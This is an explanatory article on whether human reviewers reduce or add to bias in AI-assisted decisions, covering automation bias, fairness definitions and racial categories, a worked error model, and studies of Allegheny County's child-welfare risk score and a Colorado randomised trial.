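# Human-in-the-loop AI and unequal systems: when human review reduces bias and when it does not

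## What a human in the loop is, and how a decision system can reify inequality

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in each decision an AI system informs and can change the outcome. Child-welfare screeners, judges, recruiters, doctors and benefit caseworkers work this way in some places. The software often supplies a risk score, a number that expresses how likely an outcome is for a given person or case, and the reviewer decides what to do with it. An override is a decision that departs from the software's output.

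Institutions tend to cite human review when critics object that AI systems treat some groups worse than others. They argue that software trained on past records can repeat old unfairness, but a person with judgement and authority will be there to notice. Human review is a weaker answer to the worry that a system may present past unequal treatment as information about the people who experienced it. Social scientists use the term reification for treating something society has produced, such as a category or an unequal outcome, as if it were a natural fact about people. A reviewer who takes the system's output as fact has little reason to override it.

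### In, on and out of the loop

*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines the usual terms. A person in the loop takes part in the decision, while a person on the loop supervises a process that makes decisions without them. When nobody does either, people are off (or out of) the loop. If a company lets software scan résumés and recorded interviews and reject candidates, and no one looks at the rejections, people are out of the loop. A recruiter who can change or approve an individual rejection is in it. The paper counts supervisors as in the loop too, but the distinction is useful for questions of inequality because the two roles see different things. A supervisor who watches thousands of decisions may notice that most of the flagged cases come from one neighbourhood. A caseworker with one file open cannot see that pattern, though she may know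 things about the family that no supervisor does.

Definitions also differ on whether a human's presence is enough. Crootof and colleagues include people who only rubber-stamp decisions, because they wanted to study laws that put powerless people in that role. Other writers and some laws require meaningful human involvement, which implies real authority, information and time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes the stricter view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as active involvement with the ability to intervene. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes under the influence of a machine's recommendation. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final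 say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how broadly the system's task is defined. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to travel between floors, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. Crootof and colleagues use this example to show that a narrow focus on the last step leaves out the people who choose the training data, pose the question the system answers and decide what follows from the answer. Institutional oversight means reviewing whether and how an organisation should use a system, and people who review individual decisions rarely take part in it.

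Nor is correcting bias the only reason to put a person there. Crootof and colleagues describe nine roles:

- corrective: fixing factual errors, fitting a general rule to an unusual case, or countering bias
- resilience: taking over, or stopping the system, when it breaks down
- justificatory: giving reasons for a decision
- dignitary: sparing people the indignity of judgement by machine
- accountability: bearing the legal or moral responsibility
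- stand-in: showing that someone has done something about automation
- friction: slowing the process down
- "warm body": preserving a human job
- interface: helping users deal with the system

(Some later summaries, such as AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025), give eight, leaving out the interface role.)

Each role requires different powers. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it, and one who is there to take the blame needs neither the understanding nor the power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, attributes many failures to technical design choices outside the reviewer's control and warns against making the reviewer a scapegoat. An agency that doesn't specify the role can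 easily appoint a reviewer equipped for the wrong one and then describe the post as a safeguard against bias.

### How an unequal record becomes a fact about a family

A hypothetical county has two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, with 10,000 families each. In each neighbourhood, 500 families have serious problems that endanger a child. Eastside is poorer. Its residents deal more with police, public clinics and welfare offices, which report them to the county more often. Over the years, investigators reach 200 of the 500 families in Eastside and 100 in Westside.

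The county then commissions a risk score. Nobody has a list of the families that are truly in trouble, so the developers train the model to predict which families had a problem recorded by an investigator. This recorded outcome is called the label. It occurs in 2% of Eastside families and 1% of Westside families, so a model that fits it well will give Eastside families an average score about twice as high.

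The higher score partly reflects how hard the county has looked at Eastside. But it appears in the file of one family, next to a name, and a screener will naturally read it as a property of that family. If high scores bring more investigations, the investigators will write more Eastside records, and the next version of the model will learn from those. (The county is invented, though Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives its child-welfare screeners a real score of this general kind.)

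A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a given decision. It is unwarranted if it remains between people who are alike in whatever the decision ought to depend on. Eastside and Westside have the same number of families in trouble, so flagging twice as many in Eastside is unwarranted. But an auditor with only the county's records would see rates of 2% in Eastside and 1% in Westside and conclude that twice as many flags is about right, using the earlier inequality to justify the later one.

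Developers who cannot measure a concept directly use proxies. In its guidance on bias in AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of "criminality", which developers may construct from arrests and convictions. Without a ground truth to test against, it is hard to know what a right answer would be. NIST also warns of a "fallacy of objectivity" around such systems, and states that AI technologies "can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes".

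In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) argues that biased data is too narrow an explanation for these problems. He recounts a Twitter dispute over a system that had turned non-white faces, including Barack Obama's, into white ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Zajko does not deny that data matters, but he notes that this explanation can place the source of the problem outside AI, where developers may not see it as their responsibility.

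The invented county supports his point. Suppose it corrected its records so that investigators reached the same share of troubled families everywhere, and bad housing and unstable work then raised the number of troubled families in Eastside to 800. The records would be fair and the higher scores accurate, but the scores would still present a problem that rents and wages had helped cause as a trait of each family. Whether a high score should lead to an investigation or a rent subsidy is a policy question that improving the score cannot settle.

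### The categories used to check for unfairness

Reification can also affect the groups themselves. Checking whether a score treats Black and white families differently requires recording each family's race, and *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) argues that this step is much less neutral than computer scientists usually assume. The paper describes race as a status that institutions ascribe to people, and the boundaries between races have changed over time. The 1890 US census had a category for people with "one-fourth black blood"; by 1930 the census had gone back to a single Negro category, and since 2000 respondents have been able to mark more than one race. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind because it did not consider him white, although it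 accepted that he was Caucasian.

This instability also affects modern audits. The best-known is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica took each defendant's race from the files of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which marked 343 cases as "Other". Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked one of the journalists how the office had assigned those labels, and he did not know.

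This creates a dilemma, which is easy to see in some of the standard formal definitions of fairness. In the notation used here, A is the recorded group, Y is the label and Ŷ is the model's prediction.

- *Fairness through unawareness* requires only that the system make no explicit use of A.
- *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).
- *Equality of opportunity* requires equal rates among people whose label is positive: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1).

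A designer who ignores race meets the unawareness standard at once, and in a segregated county changes very little, since addresses and benefit histories carry the same pattern. The inequality continues and becomes harder to measure. A designer who wants parity or equal opportunity needs a value of A for every person, and so, Benthall and Haynes argue, helps to entrench the categories that did the damage. (Equality of opportunity also takes the label on trust. A score that flagged exactly the 200 and 100 recorded families in Eastside and Westside would pass perfectly.)

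Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle in which institutions assign people to racial categories, sort them into separate places and networks, and expose them to unequal outcomes, which then seem to confirm the categories. They propose detecting the sorting directly, so that designers could use the resulting groups in place of A. For each tract of land, an analyst would add up residents' features relevant to skin colour and other visible traits, class and national origin, and then compute the first principal component, the combination of features that varies most between tracts. The analyst would assign each person to a "race-like" group by whether their position on that component falls above or below a threshold. Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the method, and they acknowledge that the groups it finds might not correspond to anything recognisable as race.

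Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposed solution. They argue that race is socially constructed but still has real power, so measuring something else in its place avoids the problem. A grouping derived from housing segregation may also mean little in a court, a school or a workplace, where race operates differently. And people will interpret race-like groups as races whatever the analyst intends, much as customers of genetic-testing companies interpret ancestry results as race despite geneticists' warnings.

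The last point seems hard to answer, and it leaves the method with the same risk of entrenchment it was meant to avoid. Without the existing categories, it would also be impossible to measure the disparity people actually experience, or to tell whether human review narrows it. A more modest proposal by Benthall and Haynes withstands the criticism. They would attach to every racial label a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances, so that analysts treat the label as the record of an event and not as a fixed attribute.

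### What people hope a reviewer will add

The case for human review rests on context, discretion and correction. A model uses the variables its designers chose, but a reviewer may know other relevant facts. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions knows to distrust the estimate. Discretion lets the reviewer depart from a rule that gives an unjust result in an unusual case. Correction is the hope that a second look will catch mistakes.

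Human review sometimes helps. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of review. Reviewers also still let through many false accusations.

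There is good reason to doubt that a person and a machine together will simply combine their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call that assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) reviewed 100 papers on reducing bias in AI and described people as both a remedy for bias and a source of it. Whether a reviewer reduces bias or adds to it depends largely on how they respond to the machine.

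The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

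*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers about dangerous drug orders. Correct advice from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with working without it, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Such omissions deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of fairness, where the typical example is a wrongly flagged person. Reviewers may never take a second look at a family that needs help but gets a low score. Some definitions of automation bias also leave out omissions. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe it as over-reliance on automated recommendations, which, read literally, does not cover a missing alert.

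People can also distrust algorithms too much. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data-protection authority, describes forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. After watching an algorithm make mistakes, participants tended to prefer human forecasts, even where the human error rate was up to twice as high. The two tendencies depend on more than personality. Barot notes that very short deadlines push people towards the algorithm's suggestion, and that departing from it can feel risky when others would hold the algorithm responsible for the outcome.

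People's stated opinions of machines are also a poor guide to how much machines influence them. In an experiment that Barot summarises, the more expert doctors rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but good advice improved their diagnoses and bad advice worsened them regardless of the label. All of the advice came from humans. Some apparent deference to computers may simply be the effect of hearing an answer before forming one's own.

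### A simple model of error after review

A little arithmetic helps to show when review would narrow a gap between groups. The model that follows is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let e be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong for some group. The catch rate, c, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For a yes-or-no decision, the error that remains after review is

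final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The first term counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors the reviewer added. A reviewer who accepts everything has c = w = 0, so the error rate stays at e. A reviewer who rejects everything has c = w = 100%, so the error rate becomes 1 − e.

Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of Eastside cases and 10% of Westside cases.

| | Eastside error | Westside error | Gap |
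|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Review with c = 30%, w = 5% for both | 18% | 11.5% | 6.5 points |
| The same, but c = 10% for Eastside | 22% | 11.5% | 10.5 points |
| The same, but c = 30% and w = 10% for Eastside | 22% | 11.5% | 10.5 points |

When the reviewer treats both groups alike, the new gap is the old one multiplied by (1 − c − w). Here that factor is 0.65, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. A higher w also shrinks the gap, because wrong overrides add more errors where the model was more often right. Part of the narrowing in the example comes from Westside's error rate rising from 10% to 11.5%. Review lowers a group's error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. With w at 5%, the reviewer has to catch more than 20% of the errors in Eastside and more than 45% in Westside. So to interpret a report that a disparity has narrowed, readers need to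 know whether any group's error rate fell.

The benefit of review is easily lost. In the third row, the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors about Eastside families, so the gap grows to 10.5 points and both neighbourhoods do worse than they would with the model alone. Review widens the gap whenever that catch rate is below 12.5%. In the last row, the reviewer catches errors at the same rate in both neighbourhoods but is twice as likely to overturn a correct output in Eastside, and the results are as bad as in the third row. Correct outputs outnumber errors by four to one in Eastside, so a small rise in w matters as much as a large fall in c.

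Reviewers may catch fewer errors in one group because they share the biases built into the system. At a workshop in Eindhoven in July 2025, participants studied two real decision systems, one from healthcare and one from welfare. According to AlgoSoc, the Dutch-based research programme whose doctoral researchers ran the workshop, participants observed that developers had built the systems on the reviewers' own biased intuitions, so the reviewers had trouble recognising unfairness. This is an impression from a workshop rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible, because a reviewer who already expects trouble in Eastside would not see a false alarm about an Eastside family as a mistake.

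The arithmetic adds false alarms and missed cases together, although they harm different people. It also uses the model alone as the baseline for judging the decisions people and AI make together. Screeners working without any score might be wrong in 30% of Eastside cases, in which case even the 22% in the third row would be an improvement.

More seriously, the formula does not account for how errors are counted. In practice, an evaluator compares outputs with the label, and so computes e, c and w from the county's records. The earlier score that flags exactly the 200 Eastside and 100 Westside families in those records has a measured error of zero in both neighbourhoods, although it misses 300 troubled families in Eastside and 400 in Westside. With e at zero, the formula reduces to w, so the reviewer can only make the measured result worse. A screener who picks out one of the 400 Westside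 families that investigators never reached is counted as overturning a correct output, while a screener who always agrees with the score is counted as making no mistakes.

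## Child-welfare screeners and the Allegheny risk score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to give reports of child neglect a risk score. The county has let several groups of researchers examine how its staff use the tool. Some found that screeners made the tool's results less racially unequal, while others found that the tool made screeners' decisions less racially unequal. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the groups compared the decisions with different baselines.

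### From a phone call to a score

The county's hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse, so the score has no influence on those reports. Most reports allege neglect or another problem short of abuse, and there the county has a choice. Staff call a decision to investigate "screening in". Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe the process roughly as follows:

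1. A screener takes the call and notes the allegation and the people in the household.
2. The screener looks the family up in the county's linked records, which cover earlier child-welfare cases, courts, jail and other county services.
3. The screener runs the tool. For each child in the home, a model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The software turns this into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score in the household.
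4. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number, and the default is to investigate.
5. A supervisor makes the final decision and can override the default, but must explicitly approve doing so.

The score ranks cases rather than giving a probability, and each step on the scale covers a twentieth of cases. Race is not an input. The first version of the tool also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the tool displayed the higher of the two results. The county dropped that model in November 2018, and most of the research concerns the first version.

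Screeners can check the risk score more independently if they have already reached a view before seeing it, but published accounts differ on when they write their recommendation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that they wrote it before running the tool, whereas *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes it as coming afterwards. (The two Chengs are different people.) Screeners also rarely learn what happened to the families they sent for investigation or turned away, so they have little chance to find out which of their overrides were right.

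Much of the inequality exists before anyone runs the tool. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but around half of all reports involve a Black child.

### The score alone and the screeners who used it

Cheng, Stapleton and their co-authors estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the score without screeners. The county has never done this, so the researchers made up a rule that it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, the range that the display labelled high risk. Applying this rule to discretionary reports from August 2016 to May 2018, they found that the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. With screeners using the tool, it actually investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

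Just before the paper's presentation, the county told the researchers about problems with their data, including duplicate identifiers for some children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the analysis with corrected data. The rule now selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Screeners had selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The main finding, that screeners reduced the racial gap, still held, but the accuracy result reversed. The score alone was more accurate than the screeners in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

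The corrected data also weaken the case for a cut-off of 15. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the screeners ordered. In the corrected files, the rule selects about 59% of the Black and white children combined, and the screeners about 47%, so the two gaps come from policies with quite different investigation rates. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) avoided this problem by comparing the screeners' decisions with a selection of the same number of reports based on the score alone. Using the score alone would have selected 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. The screeners selected 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Using the score alone would also have selected 65% of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of reports from elsewhere, while the screeners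 selected 58% and 57%.

To find out how this happened, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. The staff described judging a report as a whole. In one case, a friend had reported a mother of four for drug use and neglect. The caseworker considered the score of 11 low, but she recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, young children, an earlier truancy case and serious dental problems together. In another case, the score was 20 and the family had many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural-health services, but the caseworker saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody.

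Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public systems and too low if they had little. Five caseworkers also made allowances for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they did not look at race. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

These accounts have limits as an explanation because staff gave them three to five years after the decisions, when a later version of the tool was in use, and after interviewers had shown them figures on the racial gap. But *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports something similar from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they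 pointed to its heavy reliance on history and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool.

Fogliato and colleagues found that, at any given score, screeners were more likely to investigate reports involving a Black child, both before and after the tool arrived. Screeners did not follow the score more closely for one group than for the other. These findings also suggest a less flattering reason why the racial gap was smaller than under the score alone. Screeners gave weight to other factors, which differed less between Black and white families than the score did.

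When screeners depart from an unequal score for any reason, the inequality tends to shrink. Deciding each case by coin toss would have cut the model's 17.9-point gap to about zero, but it would also have left many children in danger. A smaller gap than the model's is therefore weak evidence that screeners used good judgement. Cases where the score was known to be wrong would provide better evidence.

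### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault produced such cases. For some time after the launch, certain database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit a family's history. Most displayed scores were still right or close, but some were well off, usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an earlier paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed score with the score the tool would have given with correct inputs.

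Screeners did more than follow the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they had a respectable catch rate for scores that were too low. Investigators then gave services to more than half of the underscored families they visited, and to 15% of the others in that range.

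Screeners handled scores that were too high less well than scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they clearly corrected for high scores only at the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly displayed the notice that made investigation the default, screeners and supervisors investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with the notice. A later analysis by Fogliato and colleagues found that families with a wrong notice were more likely to be investigated than similar families without one, and less likely to need services afterwards. That looks like automation bias, but only 41 reports had a wrong notice, which is too few to be sure.

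The more encouraging result is also limited because, as Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge, the errors were not random. The fault replaced real entries with zeros, so it mostly lowered the scores of families with a recorded history. Calls about these families may have sounded more worrying regardless of the score shown. The evidence shows that screeners did not blindly follow the score, but it does not measure how well they spot a wrong one.

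De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners coped because they could still open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. If the last reason matters, screeners hired later might cope less well. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this possibility with data through the end of 2019. Newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely, and veterans investigated more families at the same score. But the researchers found no evidence that veterans compensated better for the fault, so access to the correct records may have mattered more than experience.

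That kind of access helps only when a correct record exists. A screener could open the file and see three earlier reports that the tool had not counted, but no file would show that a neighbour had made those reports because the family was Black, or that a white family nearby had never been reported.

### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with the tool to their decisions without it. They used 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a report as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black child. If B and W are the shares of Black and white reports that the county investigated, the change in the gap is

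(B after − W after) − (B before − W before).

Before the county introduced the tool, it investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often. The gap then fell by 3.3 points, or about 31%. Among reports with similar allegations, families and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points. The researchers had calculated the scores for the earlier years retrospectively.

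The change can be attributed to the tool only if the two groups' rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. The county gave the tool to all its screeners at once, so there was no untreated group of neglect reports to compare against, unlike in a later randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues note that other policies and the mix of reports may also have changed around that time. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent divergence in trends before the launch. However, the gap happened to be unusually small in the last quarter before the launch, and measured from that quarter the tool seems to have had no effect. In the yearly figures, the gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, but among families with the highest scores the fall lasted.

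Removals from home allow a stronger test. Before the county introduced the score, a report about a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely than one about a white child to lead to removal within three months. That gap fell by 1.9 points afterward. The researchers then used abuse reports as a control group, since the county investigates all of those whatever the score. Any other reform that narrowed the racial gap in removals should have narrowed it among abuse reports too. Subtracting the change among abuse reports left a fall of 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap. The 48% figure is uncertain because the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 3.5 points to roughly no change. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals must come from a change in which families screeners sent to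 them.

The error rates suggest that the smaller gap did not come from the county failing more white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed if the county declined to investigate and then placed a child in foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of white reports and from 3.02% to 2.70% of Black reports. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. The larger fall in missed cases among white reports suggests that the gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families, whom screeners had previously passed over.

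Two of the study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that the county contracted them to build the tool, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data-analytics consultancy. These ties make replication desirable, and other researchers can apply for the data. Research beyond this study, the one most favourable to the tool, also has ties to the developers. Chouldechova, who co-wrote the papers on the software fault, had earlier published an account of the tool's development with Vaithianathan. A county-commissioned evaluation by two Stanford researchers in 2019 also found a smaller racial gap in investigations, though it had less data and the gap in accuracy may have widened.

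### Which comparison, and how much discretion

The table shows the gap in investigation rates between Black children and others, in percentage points. The studies cover different years and exclude different reports, and some count children while others count reports, so the figures are more comparable within a row than across rows.

| Study | Screeners before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Score alone |
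|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

The claim that people improved on the tool compares screeners using it with the score alone (last column), while the claim that the tool improved on people compares them with screeners before they had it (first column). Both can be true because the gap for screeners with the tool is the smallest in its row, or tied for smallest. The first claim has stronger support. Every study that estimated the score alone found a much larger gap, whereas estimates of the tool's effect on screeners range from zero to 3.3 points. The studies that found little effect took their "before" figures from 2015 and 2016, while Rittenhouse and colleagues went back to 2010, which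 may explain part of the difference.

A county deciding whether to buy a tool already has screeners, so the first column is the relevant one. The last column matters to a county that has the tool and is considering spending less on screeners. Allegheny's leaders say they never use the tool to save money on screeners, but critics have worried that austerity might one day push an agency to do so.

The improvement over unaided screeners was largest where screeners had the least freedom to depart from the tool, which is evidence against crediting free human judgement. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which the county investigates by default, the racial gap in investigations fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that after the launch, racial gaps varied less among the 29 screeners with enough cases to compare, and the most extreme gaps shrank. They conclude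 that the default limited the role of bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this pattern. After the launch, investigations of the highest-scoring families rose for both groups, slightly more for white children.

Supervisors kept some discretion under the default. Cheng and colleagues found that they still screened out 21% of the children it covered. The default also made investigations that did not lead to foster care within six months more common among the highest-scoring reports, though fewer investigations ended without a substantiated allegation. Some of the families whose children were not placed in foster care may have received useful help, and others may have gone through a frightening visit without any benefit.

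A default can narrow the gap in treatment between families with the same score, but not the gap in scores between Black and white children. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had scores high enough to trigger the default. If the county investigated all of these children and a hypothetical 40% of the rest, regardless of race, it would investigate 59.5% of Black children and 52.5% of white children. This would be a gap of 7 points without any screener treating equal scores differently. The default may therefore narrow the part of the gap that comes from screeners treating similar scores differently, while their judgement may narrow the part that comes from unequal scores. Whether a 7-point gap is fair depends on what the score measures.

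### Removal from home as a label

The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. A court orders the removal, but county child-welfare staff investigate the family and bring the case, so the training label records how the system responded to families in the past. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that involvement with the agency was bound to raise the risk of removal, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". The reification charge is most concrete here, because the tool estimates how likely the system is to take a child if it investigates, and the screen presents the result as the family's level of risk.

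Staff also had more ordinary objections to the label. Some children enter foster care because of a conflict with their parents, without abuse or neglect. Others are in danger, but removal would be the wrong response. The label also covers removals over two years, while screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, such as whether there is food in the fridge or whether the person in charge is drunk. Scoring screeners against later removals therefore tests them on a question they were not trying to answer. The model that predicted repeat reports had an even weaker label, since separated parents could trigger it by reporting each other.

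As with the invented county's label, any unequal treatment in past removals would carry over into the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence of such treatment in Michigan, where Baron and colleagues found that calls involving Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls involving white children with the same potential for later maltreatment. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that unwarranted disparity fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7 after the county introduced the tool, but their measure uses foster-care placement to identify future maltreatment. They argue that comparisons over time remain informative because the tool probably did not change how often removal decisions are wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the before-and-after result, but it does not show that removal is an equally reliable sign of maltreatment for both groups.

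A related problem is that the county's data include therapy a family gets through a public programme but not therapy it pays for privately. Cheng and colleagues quote the county's published response that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. Benefit claims therefore do not always raise the score, but a supervisor pointed out that people on benefits may also have more entries for public mental-health care or arrests, which can raise it.

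Other design choices have similar effects. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) summarises a critique by Gerchick and colleagues, who argue that combining scores across a household makes people "risky by association", and that developers were in effect setting policy without democratic oversight. Displaying the highest score among the children also gives larger families more chances of a high score, and in Allegheny, reports involving Black children tend to list more children.

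The developers' best reply is evidence from outside the agency. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with higher scores on the tool's second version were hospitalized with injuries more often. Caseworkers do not decide which children are hospitalized, so the score evidently captures some real danger as well as the county's past practices. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that poverty is a cause of maltreatment, and that in several studies racial differences in child-welfare contact shrink or reverse once researchers account for income. On this view, many of the higher scores are accurate. This evidence does not establish whether a given score indicates the same danger for families who use public services as for families who do not.

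Screeners can discount a score they distrust, but they cannot change what the tool predicts or which records it uses. The county and its developers changed both in 2018, when they stopped predicting repeat reports and stopped using public-assistance records.

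## A randomised trial of a risk score in child protection

Allegheny County gave its tool to every screener at once, so nobody can be sure what they would have decided without it. A large county in Colorado later tested a similar score in a randomised trial. For 17 months from November 2020, staff could see the score for a randomly selected group of families but not for the rest. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children and found that children came to less harm when staff could see the score, even though staff did not investigate high-scoring cases more often. Neither researcher built the tool, but the study belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who developed Allegheny's tool.

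### Who saw the score

In this county, three or four teams of staff meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Each team has about five members and at least one supervisor. One member looks up records while another types notes. The team's decision must be unanimous, and teams investigate about 30% of reports. Staff do not contact most of the other families, who often never learn that someone reported them.

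The score runs from 1 to 20 and, like Allegheny's, ranks children by their chance of removal from home within two years. It depends mostly on the household's past dealings with child protection and does not use the new allegation. Staff could already look up nearly everything the model used. No score made investigation the default, and teams were free to ignore the tool. Their notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available, and some teams probably looked at the score without writing it down.

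The trial randomised households, identified by the mother, and children stayed in the same group if they were reported again. For control families, the team saw no score and worked as usual. An earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, randomised by team and day, so a family with repeated reports was likely to get a score eventually, which made the two groups less distinct.

The tool's developers made mistakes in running the randomisation. They overwrote the status of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills drop from the analysis. The attempted repair moved 80 children out of the control group and gave larger sibling groups with no listed mother a better chance of getting a score. Grimon and Mills adjust for the sibling problem. Under the least favourable assumption about the 80 children, the main effect shrinks by about a fifth and just misses significance at the 10% level.

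### Fewer injuries, the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Caseworkers do not write these records, so the results avoid the main objection to using removal as a label. The researchers built an index from six counts that start 30 days after the report: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and diagnosed maltreatment.

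Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 5% of the time. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Injury-related admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The overall rate of investigation did not change.

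The 21% figure attracts the most attention, but it is less certain than the index (p = 0.068). All six counts fell, though none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The most striking result is the fall in the share of children with extremely high harm (the top 1% of the whole sample) from 1.5% to 0.6%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test in advance.

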